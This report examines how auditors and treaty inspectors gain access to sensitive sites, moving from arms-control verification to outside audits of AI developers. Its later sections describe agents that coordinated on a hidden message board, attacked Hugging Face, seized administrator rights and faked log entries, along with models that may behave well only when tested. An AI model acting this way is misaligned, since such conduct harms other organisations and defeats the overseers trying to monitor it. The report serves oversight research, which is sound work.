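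Output limits therefore protect weights and large datasets but do little for training methods, dangerous instructions, passwords or business plans. To protect those, the developer has to choose the right reader and restrict what that person sees. Even for weights, the protection is incomplete, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it. The developer may need to limit the number of questions as well.

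A developer that refuses to let an auditor work with the weights should be able to explain why an output limit wouldn't be enough. Refusing to hand over a training method needs a different justification.

### How much detection is enough

Rival states have fewer ways to protect themselves than companies, which can vet auditors and sue them for breach of contract. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that more monitoring seems to reduce the fear of cheating, because a state that can see everything its rival does can respond before the rival gains an advantage. But the monitoring may also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

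Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model of this problem. One state could secretly arm, and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. Any agreement has to satisfy two requirements:

- **Transparency:** Inspectors must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating doesn't pay.
- **Security:** Inspectors must not learn so much that their own state would do better to break the agreement and exploit the information.

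A simplified example shows how the transparency requirement works. Suppose a state gains 10 from undetected cheating, loses 30 if it is caught, and gets 0 if it complies. If the probability of detection is *p*, cheating earns it on average:

10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 10 − 40*p*

Suppose a developer would gain 10 from undetected cheating and lose 30 if caught. Inspectors would then need at least a 25% chance of catching a violation to remove the expected gain from cheating. If undetected cheating gained 90, they would need a 75% chance. But if the gain stayed at 10 and the loss rose to 90, a 10% chance would be enough. A regulator that can impose heavy fines may therefore manage with less intrusive access, if developers expect it to impose them.

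Suppose the agreement is worth 20 to the inspecting state, and inspections with a 25% chance of detection would also reveal military weaknesses in the inspected state that the inspecting state could exploit for a gain of 8. The inspecting state would still do better to keep the agreement, so the inspected state can tolerate the disclosure.

But if the inspections took place on a base full of other secrets, the information might be worth 30. The inspecting state would then be tempted to break the agreement and use what it had learned. Less intrusive inspections might be safe but would have less than a 25% chance of catching a violation. In that case the states can't reach an agreement, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

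Coe and Vaynman call these other secrets "colocated" with whatever the agreement limits. They compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which happens in a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors enforcing the second ban might have to visit many military bases, where weapons work could be disguised as conventional explosives testing. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argues that the harder it is to distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian use, the more monitoring an agreement needs.

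AI training falls somewhere in between. Daley notes that a large cluster of chips is fairly easy to find, but that commercial and intelligence secrets may be in the same place as the training that inspectors want to check.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring revealed no other secrets, the states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state could allow more inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Fear of cheating therefore isn't enough to explain why states refuse inspectors.

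Coe and Vaynman's historical cases support this. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The major powers did agree to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage without admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also find the problem in the Cold War and in Iraq, whose government feared that inspectors would help its enemies.

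Still, states sometimes agree to limits. CNAS (2022), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that they have refrained from using certain weapons even during total war, so it considers why arms control succeeds in some cases and fails in others.

The main reply to Coe and Vaynman is that technology could let inspectors check compliance without seeing the secrets. Harack and colleagues propose installing verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Computers there could process secret records and release only the answer. In the example above, this would raise the chance of detection without giving the inspecting state more to exploit. Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make rules about computing in data centres verifiable this way, but they are much less hopeful about detailed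 rules for AI-enabled weapons.

Daley is more cautious. Even a series of reports that reveal only whether a developer complied might show how often it runs experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and hiring records, or store them until it has better tools to analyse them. The inspected state must consider these risks before agreeing, so better technology might make it less willing to share data.

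Technology also can't settle how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both figures as political judgments. The two governments also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

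### Four questions about a refusal

An auditor can weigh the two sides for a single piece of evidence by asking:

1. Does checking the claim require this item?
2. What specific harm would disclosure cause, and who would have to learn the secret for it to happen?
3. Would a less revealing form of the evidence be enough?
4. Could a vetted third person examine it instead?

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons but refuses to share the test results. The auditor needs those results, including the full transcripts, because a summary score could hide a poor test. But the developer can point to a specific harm from disclosure, since the transcripts may contain hazardous information that almost anyone could misuse.

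The developer could offer a less revealing version of the evidence. It could remove dangerous details from the transcripts but still disclose how many questions it asked, how it tried to draw out the model's abilities and how it graded the answers. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing sensitive information that isn't central to the results. But an expert may need the removed details to judge whether the questions were hard enough.

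A vetted biologist should therefore read the full transcripts in a secure room and report on the quality of the test. The room would stop the biologist from copying files but not from remembering a short procedure, so the vetting matters more than the room. The developer could justifiably keep the transcripts from the public and most of the audit team, but not from the biologist.

Whether a developer can reasonably withhold parts of its training recipe depends on the claim being checked. To check that the developer removed virology papers, an auditor needs only the dataset entries and perhaps the filtering rules, so the developer can reasonably withhold the rest. But if the developer claims that it never rewarded the model for deceiving users, the auditor needs the training code.

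The harm here is commercial. The developer should identify the parts of the recipe that rivals don't already know and explain how rivals would benefit from learning them, rather than just call the whole recipe proprietary.

For the virology claim, a controlled search of the dataset may well be enough, and the auditor would take away only the number of matches. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share, though the auditor would then need a reason to trust the AI's work.

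If someone still has to read the training recipe, the developer should worry that this person will take it to a competitor, which a biology clearance wouldn't prevent. The reader should be someone who doesn't advise competitors and agrees not to work for one for a set period afterwards. The developer might also offer to disclose more later, since a training method loses commercial value once rivals have caught up. That offer wouldn't make sense for the biological transcripts, which could be just as dangerous a year later.

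## Restricted access to protected sites under arms control treaties

Arms control negotiators had to work out how inspectors could enter a secret site without learning everything in it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, a member state that suspects a violation can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. The accused state has no right to keep the inspectors out, but it can use procedures called "managed access" to limit what they see.

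### A challenge inspection hour by hour

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, establishes the right to demand an inspection. Most of the time limits are in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The OPCW's director-general acknowledges the request | 1 hour after receiving it |
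| The OPCW's Executive Council may block the inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request |
| The inspected state learns which site the team will visit | At least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival in the country |
| The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team arrives in the country |
| The inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival |
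| The team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival, or 24 hours if the site is a declared one |
| Any dispute over the perimeter ends | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
| The team enters the site | 108 hours after arrival, but much sooner at a declared site |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours after it begins, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team returns to its office |
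| Draft final report | 20 days after the inspection ends |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection ends |

The requesting state sends its request to the director-general and the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, at the same time. The state must name the country, the point of entry and the type of site, and explain what it suspects and why. It can withhold the exact location until the inspected state is due to receive notice.

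An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all council members, or 31, vote to stop it because they consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. OPCW rules require the council to meet within 12 hours, but a member's absence has the same effect as a vote to go ahead.

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop at which 28 experts worked through a fictional case. The United States suspected an invented country of making chemical weapons at a 700-acre industrial complex, and requested an inspection at 7.45 on a Monday morning. The OPCW wanted to send 30 inspectors but couldn't find enough seats on commercial flights, so an advance team of four landed at 5 p.m. on Tuesday.

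The two sides then negotiate a perimeter. The inspected state may propose a different one, but it must enclose the entire requested area. If they can't agree, the inspected state's perimeter stands. A larger area might suit a state with something to hide, because it keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings at first and gives them more ground to search later.

In the workshop's scenario, the accused government wouldn't let the advance team leave the airport area until the other inspectors and all the equipment had arrived. The full team reached the complex at 2 a.m. on Thursday, 33 hours after the first four inspectors had landed, and entered at 5 a.m. on Sunday, when the 108 hours ran out. Counting the minimum 12 hours' notice, the government would have had five days to prepare.

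The state has less time before it must let the team into a declared site. At most declared sites, the team enters after a briefing and a discussion of its plan, which together can take no more than three hours. At a declared site for developing chemical weapons, managed access must begin within 12 hours of the team's arrival at the perimeter.

While they wait outside, inspectors can watch the exits, take samples of air, soil and waste water, and check departing lorries. They can't search people or private cars. Tucker mentions a trial inspection at a chemical plant during a change of shift. Dozens of vehicles left at once, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and lorries carrying drums. Someone with incriminating documents in a private car could have driven past them.

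After the inspection, the inspected state can comment on the draft report and mark confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW decides which of the state's changes to accept. In the report, the inspectors must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and how far these allowed them to do their job.

The Executive Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs.

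### Managed access

The inspected state can point out sensitive areas during the briefing, before the team writes its first plan. The two sides then negotiate what the inspectors may see and do in each place. The treaty lists several methods of protection:

- Staff can remove sensitive papers from offices.
- They can cover equipment, stores and displays, log off computers and switch off instruments that show data.
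- They can limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or the substances these break down into, are present.
- They can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms instead of visiting all of them.
- In exceptional cases, they can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

A state that uses these protections to give less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to provide another way of answering the concern that led to the inspection. If it covers a machine, it must try to show that the machine isn't being used for the suspected purpose, perhaps by lifting part of the cover. If it closes a room, it might let an inspector look in from the doorway.

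The state may protect its national security, but it can't use that right to hide a violation. It must allow as much access as it can, taking into account any constitutional rules on property and searches. The inspectors should start with the least intrusive method they find acceptable, collect only facts relevant to the accusation and discard anything that turns out to be irrelevant.

Nobody at the site has the authority to decide whether an alternative is good enough. In the workshop's scenario, the government let inspectors into only five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, drawn at random. When the team leader asked to see what looked like a high-security area, the government refused because it wasn't among the five. If one room had held a secret weapons laboratory, the inspectors would have had a one-in-three chance of finding it.

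Choosing at random works much better when a violation would have to be spread across many similar places. Suppose a state has 100 identical storage bunkers and has hidden weapons in 20 of them. If inspectors open ten at random, the chance that they miss every weapon is:

80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91 ≈ 10%

The inspectors therefore have about a 90% chance of finding at least one, while the state has kept 90 bunkers closed. Several workshop participants thought the inspectors should have walked through the laboratory with all the doors open before choosing their five rooms. The treaty partly supports this view, because it refers to buildings of the inspectors' own choice.

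The OPCW's equipment for analysing samples can run "blinding" software, which hides part of the result to protect trade secrets. At the strictest of five levels, it reports only whether a listed chemical of the most restricted class is present. The chemist can't tell which chemical it found, how good the match was or even whether the machine is working properly. Blinding also conceals any weapon made from a chemical that isn't on the treaty's lists.

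Tucker reports a suggestion for avoiding this: the chemist would run the full analysis while the inspected state's own people watched. They could see that nobody was collecting unrelated secrets, though the chemist would still see the result.

### A plant with a secret process

Suppose a company makes a weedkiller using a secret catalyst, and another state suspects that the plant also makes a nerve agent. The inspectors need to know whether anyone is making a banned chemical there, but not how the company makes its weedkiller.

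At the briefing, the company names the reactor hall as sensitive. Its staff remove the recipes, cover the catalyst vessel and switch off the screens that show temperature and pressure. One inspector walks through the hall while the others wait at the door. Tucker gives this arrangement as a reasonable use of managed access in a pilot plant. If the inspector wants to know what is under the cover, the staff lift it enough to show where the pipes lead.

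The team samples the plant's waste and tests it only for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. It also examines purchase orders, production logs and invoices. The company could black out supplier and customer names but leave the quantities. If the plant had bought far more raw material than its weedkiller sales could account for, the inspectors would want to know where the rest went.

None of these checks reveals the catalyst, and together they could make production of a known nerve agent hard to hide. They would be weaker against an agent that isn't on the lists, or a small batch made months earlier. The OPCW also estimated that a team would have time to analyse only about five to seven samples on site, and would have to take them at least 48 hours before the inspection ended to be sure of having the results before leaving.

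If the company refused to let even one inspector into the hall, it would have to offer something else, such as more samples from the pipes leading out of the hall. If that didn't convince the inspectors, they would report what they couldn't see and how this affected their findings.

British officials who ran trial inspections at government sites concluded that owners can give inspectors some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They also found that inspectors became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful, because the inspectors felt led around.

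### Nuclear treaties and national security exceptions

The International Atomic Energy Agency also uses managed access. Countries can accept its 1997 Model Additional Protocol on top of their ordinary nuclear inspections. Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or prevent the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons. The arrangements must still let the agency obtain credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

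Under Article 5, a state that can't provide any access to certain places away from its declared nuclear sites must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency without delay by other means. If the agency wanted environmental samples from such a place, the state might let it take them from an adjacent location. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when its inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there.

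The United States accepted this protocol but excluded any application that would give the agency access to activities of direct national security significance, or to places and information associated with them. Unlike managed access, which limits how an inspection happens, this exclusion can prevent an inspection, and the United States then has no duty to offer the agency an alternative. Other countries accepted the exclusion for a state already known to have nuclear weapons, but it would have defeated the protocol's purpose in a country that had promised to have none.

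A US law, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, allows the president to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The Convention itself allows states to protect national security during an inspection but not to refuse one for that reason, so a president who used this power would break the treaty.

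The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but hasn't entered into force, limits the area that an inspected state can restrict. Inspectors looking for signs of a nuclear explosion could search up to 1,000 square kilometres. Within that area, the state could declare restricted-access sites, each no larger than 4 square kilometres and together no larger than 50 square kilometres, or 5% of the largest permitted search area.

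Even at these sites, the state would have to admit some inspectors for specific tasks if they could show that they needed to enter to do their job. However, starting an inspection under the nuclear test ban treaty would be harder than under the chemical weapons treaty, because at least 30 of the 51 members of the test ban treaty's executive council would have to vote for it.

### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

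The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but contains no verification measures, as Whitehair and Brugger explain in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add some. States would declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. By July 2001 the chairman had produced a 218-page compromise draft.

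The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol on 25 July. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that it would put secrets at risk and wouldn't catch violators.

Mahley explained that trade secrets in biology can look harmless. The size of a factory's equipment can reveal how much of a product the company expects to sell, and an ordinary-looking arrangement of machines may make the company more efficient than its rivals. Companies would therefore have to hide a great deal and still couldn't be sure that inspectors hadn't worked out the rest. Hiding so much might also make an innocent company look guilty. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and feared exposing its weaknesses.

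His second argument was that biological weapons work is harder to detect than chemical weapons work. Factories that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are limited in number and need recognisable equipment, because the substances are toxic and corrosive. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant facilities. He said his government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those wouldn't produce reliable information.

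In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States thought that the protocol failed on both transparency and security. Better protection for trade secrets would have addressed only the security objection.

American drug companies worried about their secrets, their reputations and the cost of new rules. They supported declarations and investigations of specific suspicions but opposed routine visits. According to Seachrist in the trade publication BioWorld, they argued that a violator with plenty of warning could clean up by flushing its equipment with bleach. Companies with nothing to hide would then bear most of the burden.

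Supporters of the protocol thought the United States had exaggerated the risks. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, point out that statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had backed the chairman's text as the basis for a deal. They argue that several American concerns were not supported by the draft itself. They also argue that the protocol did not have to catch violators by itself, since it would have worked alongside export controls, defences against disease and the threat of a response to any attack.

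Dando notes that the negotiators' mandate required them to protect commercial information and legitimate national security needs. Mahley acknowledged that the draft contained safeguards but judged them insufficient. Some Americans disagreed with him. According to the introduction to Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), James Leonard, a former US ambassador, admitted that the protocol was imperfect but told Congress that completing it would improve American security.

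Supporters had some evidence from the British trial inspections, which had shown that hosts could let inspectors into highly sensitive buildings and still protect secrets. But those trials took place at government sites, and the inspectors were looking for chemical weapons. The trials didn't show whether a drug company could hide its production methods from an expert in biology.

CSIS (2004), a report from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how groups of industry experts challenged the prevailing view that effective monitoring must compromise trade or defence secrets. More than a dozen senior scientists and managers then drew up detailed plans for trial inspections to test whether monitoring could work without exposing such secrets, but by then the talks had been over for three years.

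Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the negotiations would have reached an impasse even without the American decision, because some states had wanted to weaken the convention all along. Mahley had complained about countries that wanted to delete the protection for commercial secrets and abolish export controls. But the United States ended the talks before it became clear whether those disputes would have prevented an agreement.

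### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the inspection powers that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. The strongest is the challenge inspection, but OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state had requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997.

States did suspect one another of violating the treaty. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of doing so, and Cuba had accused the United States of violations at its base in Guantánamo Bay. Since then, chemical weapons have been used in Syria and elsewhere. States have preferred to ask the OPCW for other kinds of missions, and it has carried out special operations in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom.

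The experts at Tucker's workshop offered several reasons for this reluctance. An accuser might have to reveal how it got its intelligence, and the accused might demand an inspection in return. A request made without private talks beforehand would insult many governments, but such talks could give a violator time to remove the evidence. If the inspectors then found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and the accused would claim innocence.

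Inspectors would probably find nothing conclusive, because a violator with filled chemical shells in a building would do better to refuse entry than to let inspectors find them. The experts therefore wanted governments to treat a challenge inspection as a way to clarify a suspicion. They thought the first request was long overdue, but that a trivial one would do more harm than good.

Another explanation, from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, is that states don't bother to accuse a violator with a powerful ally. The OPCW also points out that the treaty's drafters designed the procedure for a different political environment.

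Years without use have left practical gaps. By May 2025, 51 member states still hadn't named the airports or other points of entry that inspectors should use, and 107 hadn't provided any information about radio frequencies. The OPCW says it is ready to conduct an inspection, but warns that such gaps could seriously slow its response.

It is hard to know how much the unused power to request inspections matters. It may have deterred some violations, since a state planning one couldn't be certain that no other state would request an inspection. But a state that had watched its rivals make accusations for decades without requesting an inspection would have less reason to fear one.

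### Applying the treaties to AI

The chemical treaty's duty to offer another way to show compliance is the rule that best fits AI. A developer could allow a controlled search of its training data, much as the weedkiller company could let inspectors test its waste. The treaty's report on access would also be useful, because readers would then learn how any withheld evidence had affected the auditor's conclusion. An AI treaty could also adapt the test ban's cap on restricted sites by limiting the share of a data centre's chips that a state may keep closed. Five per cent of a very large data centre might be enough for a dangerous training run, so the treaty would also have to limit the total computing power kept closed.

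Other parts of the procedure would work badly for AI. Inspectors at a chemical plant watch for lorries because weapons and production equipment are bulky. A copy of a model's weights can leave on a drive in somebody's pocket or over a network, and staff can delete a file in much less than 108 hours. An AI inspection would need records made before anybody raised a suspicion, in a form the developer couldn't alter.

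Managed access also depends on the secret being irrelevant to what inspectors need to verify, as the weedkiller company's catalyst is irrelevant to whether it makes nerve agents. In AI development, training code can be both secret and the evidence inspectors need, and they couldn't examine it if the computers were logged off. In Tucker's time, the OPCW didn't recruit specialists in examining computers.

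AI inspectors would also be harder to hire and keep than nuclear or chemical inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors' procedures would also need constant revision because the technology changes so quickly, whereas procedures under the chemical treaty have changed little since 1997.

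Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements gives some idea of how much access states might accept. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, used it to score 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features:

- how many ways of checking compliance the agreement has
- how much access inspectors get
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or reject them
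- what it provides about states' own monitoring, for example by satellite
- how many stages of a weapon's life it covers

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, had the highest score, 58.69. But there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, while the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly over each other's territory, scored 36.47, above the average for agreements on more dangerous weapons.

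Wan and colleagues attribute these exceptions to politics. The two superpowers had the same reasons to demand strict inspections and the same ability to insist on them. Agreements among many countries tended to have weaker verification, even when the weapons were just as dangerous. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect states to accept reporting duties and inspections triggered by particular events more readily than deep access to systems and training data.

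The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, although users can change them in the online tool. The scores also measure a treaty's design, so a power that no state has used can still raise its score. A developer or government could cite the low scores as evidence that light checks on AI are normal, but the Biological Weapons Convention shows only that states accepted a ban they couldn't verify.

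Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the choice of inspector depends on how many countries sign a treaty. In two-party treaties, states inspected each other under 95% of the mechanisms. Treaties with more members used international organisations about ten times as often, and those organisations relied far more on cameras, seals and other remote monitoring. For AI, the researchers propose continuous monitoring of computing power, with inspections that start automatically when something looks wrong.

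Inspections triggered by anomalies would spare governments from accusing each other, which none has been willing to do formally under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Someone would still have to decide what counts as an anomaly. A state that feared inspections would push for a high threshold, and a state that trained its models in unusual ways might be inspected often without breaking any rule.

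## Negotiating access inside an AI company

The chemical weapons treaty specifies to the hour when inspectors may enter a site. An evaluator embedded in an AI company must negotiate terms that a treaty would otherwise set, such as which systems to open, which employees to interview and who may cut passages from the report.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised its evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also pledged "employee-like access" on 12 September.

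An employee who notices an odd test result can search old messages, open the code and ask whoever ran the test, without first explaining why. An auditor who doesn't yet know what went wrong needs the same freedom. But a company can discipline its employees, and they don't usually spend the following month working inside a competitor, as an auditor might. The company therefore has some reason to offer an auditor less access than the pledge implies, and how much less has depended on the terms of each engagement.

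### Scope and time in the Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 of them used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, a nonprofit, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes both their findings and their terms of access.

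The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

METR had wanted a broader investigation. The day before the agreement, it had published a description of what such an investigation could cover, including whether an incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The agreement left out all three questions. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

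OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which run from the first time a model gained administrator access to the software store to the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates make sense for reconstructing the attack, but OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they went on compromising the company's own systems after 13 July.

The end date weakened even an answer to a question that was in scope. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers running the store, so they could have changed or deleted messages before OpenAI copied them. The investigators thought this unlikely but had no transcripts from that week to check against.

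A company can reasonably insist on a defined question, because it has to find the records and clear people to discuss them. The auditor can accept the question and still ask for one exception, the right to look at evidence from outside the agreed period when it affects the reliability of an answer about that period.

The planned visit lasted from the evening of 29 July to the night of 31 July. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, and then the full 1.2 million entries late on the final day. They wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

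On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. They offered to go ahead without it, provided they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted, because reconstructing everything they had asked for would have taken much longer. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August to question staff about how it had put the existing data together.

The investigators then tested how much of the relevant activity their transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages from the board at random, identified 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three of the 15 in their transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the test with around 300 messages and estimated the share covered at roughly 30%, so an inquiry that ended on schedule would have rested on less than a third of the relevant activity.

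OpenAI responded by inviting the investigators a third time, on 15 and 16 August, and giving them 1,196 more transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators estimated that these covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

METR says the third visit was meant to fix the gap described in the second draft. The investigators had no power to demand the missing transcripts, but they could say publicly that transcripts were missing, and this seems to have been enough to prompt the visit. OpenAI deserves credit for checking the investigators' estimate and acting on it. A less cooperative company could have published the incomplete version and called it an independent investigation.

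OpenAI had its own reasons to keep the visit short. Its staff were still investigating the incident, and nine of its researchers made time for interviews. But the auditor loses working time while the company looks for files. An agreement could avoid this by counting the auditor's working days from when the data arrives.

### Systems and computing power

The investigators never got to query the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it also prevented outsiders from changing the instructions and rerunning the model to see whether it still attacked.

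The investigators also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure. They had to ask for each dataset, so they could request only those they knew existed. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents themselves had faked. These entries all appeared to be small experiments.

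The investigators' access also depended on how much computing power they could use. The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, one pass through them would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the 40 million tokens a minute that OpenAI first allowed. On the last visit, OpenAI allowed 400 million a minute, which would cut this to about 16 minutes. The investigators used free credits worth about $400,000.

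They spent those credits on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, because they couldn't read so much text themselves. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

A developer would have good reason not to send its transcripts to a rival's servers for a second analysis. As a compromise, it could install another developer's freely downloadable model on its own computers and let the auditor use that model to repeat part of the analysis.

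### Devices and escorts in the pilot review

METR and Redwood had a second arrangement with OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to try out embedded evaluation on the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The Hugging Face investigators, who worked partly in the same weeks, could use only the datasets they were given.

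The pilot researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", which made copying code or transcripts much harder. OpenAI had reason to be cautious because METR had had security lapses that spring, and OpenAI's models had gone beyond their limits in outside tests that summer.

Because the company owns the machine, it may be able to see the auditor's searches and read a draft before the auditor is ready to share it. During the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators wrote part of their first draft on the premises, and OpenAI sent it to the investigators' outside accounts the next morning. The European Commission can make a developer switch off logging during an evaluation, but a private auditor would have to negotiate for that.

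Escorts have a similar drawback, because an engineer may speak less freely about a manager's decision when a colleague from the legal department is sitting nearby. A company could escort auditors through the building but let them interview staff in private. For devices, it could promise in writing not to read the auditors' notes and let an agreed third party check what leaves the building.

Time limits affected the pilot too. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it existed on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it. OpenAI later told them it had made fixes, but they hadn't verified these when they published. The next agreement could easily include a return visit to check any fixes.

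### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro reports that in the announcement OpenAI promised them "deep access" to internal models and systems, including source code and technical documentation, with each assessor receiving what its evaluation needed.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
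| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, researchers | Agreed claims, specific models and specific periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful results | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | One training run |
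| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Selected models, the tests and their results, researchers | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo will check four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that any reasoning about it would be detectable. The third claim is valuable because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. Apollo has argued elsewhere that auditors need deeper access because of such models. Records of everyday use inside the company are useful here because a model has less reason to suspect a test during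 that use.

Auditors can also use training records to answer questions that testing can't. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites an example from John Steidley, chief of staff at the research group Palisade. If a model does well in a test of whether it resists being shut down, auditors need the training data and logs to find out whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

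METR's agreement with OpenAI limits it to one training run, but METR chooses its own priorities there and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. According to thezvi, a newsletter on AI, METR had asked for a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. METR and OpenAI have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover the monitoring system. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their first six weeks with about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would see how test results affect decisions to release a model.

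These agreements go well beyond the old practice of lending an outsider a nearly finished model for a week or so, but they don't give assessors the access an employee has. None of the assessors can read Slack, where staff message each other. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, compared the arrangement to being an "employee" with no Slack and a list of approved colleagues, in an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

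Thezvi also objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An employee with ordinary access might notice that a required review never happened, but an assessor studying one training run probably wouldn't.

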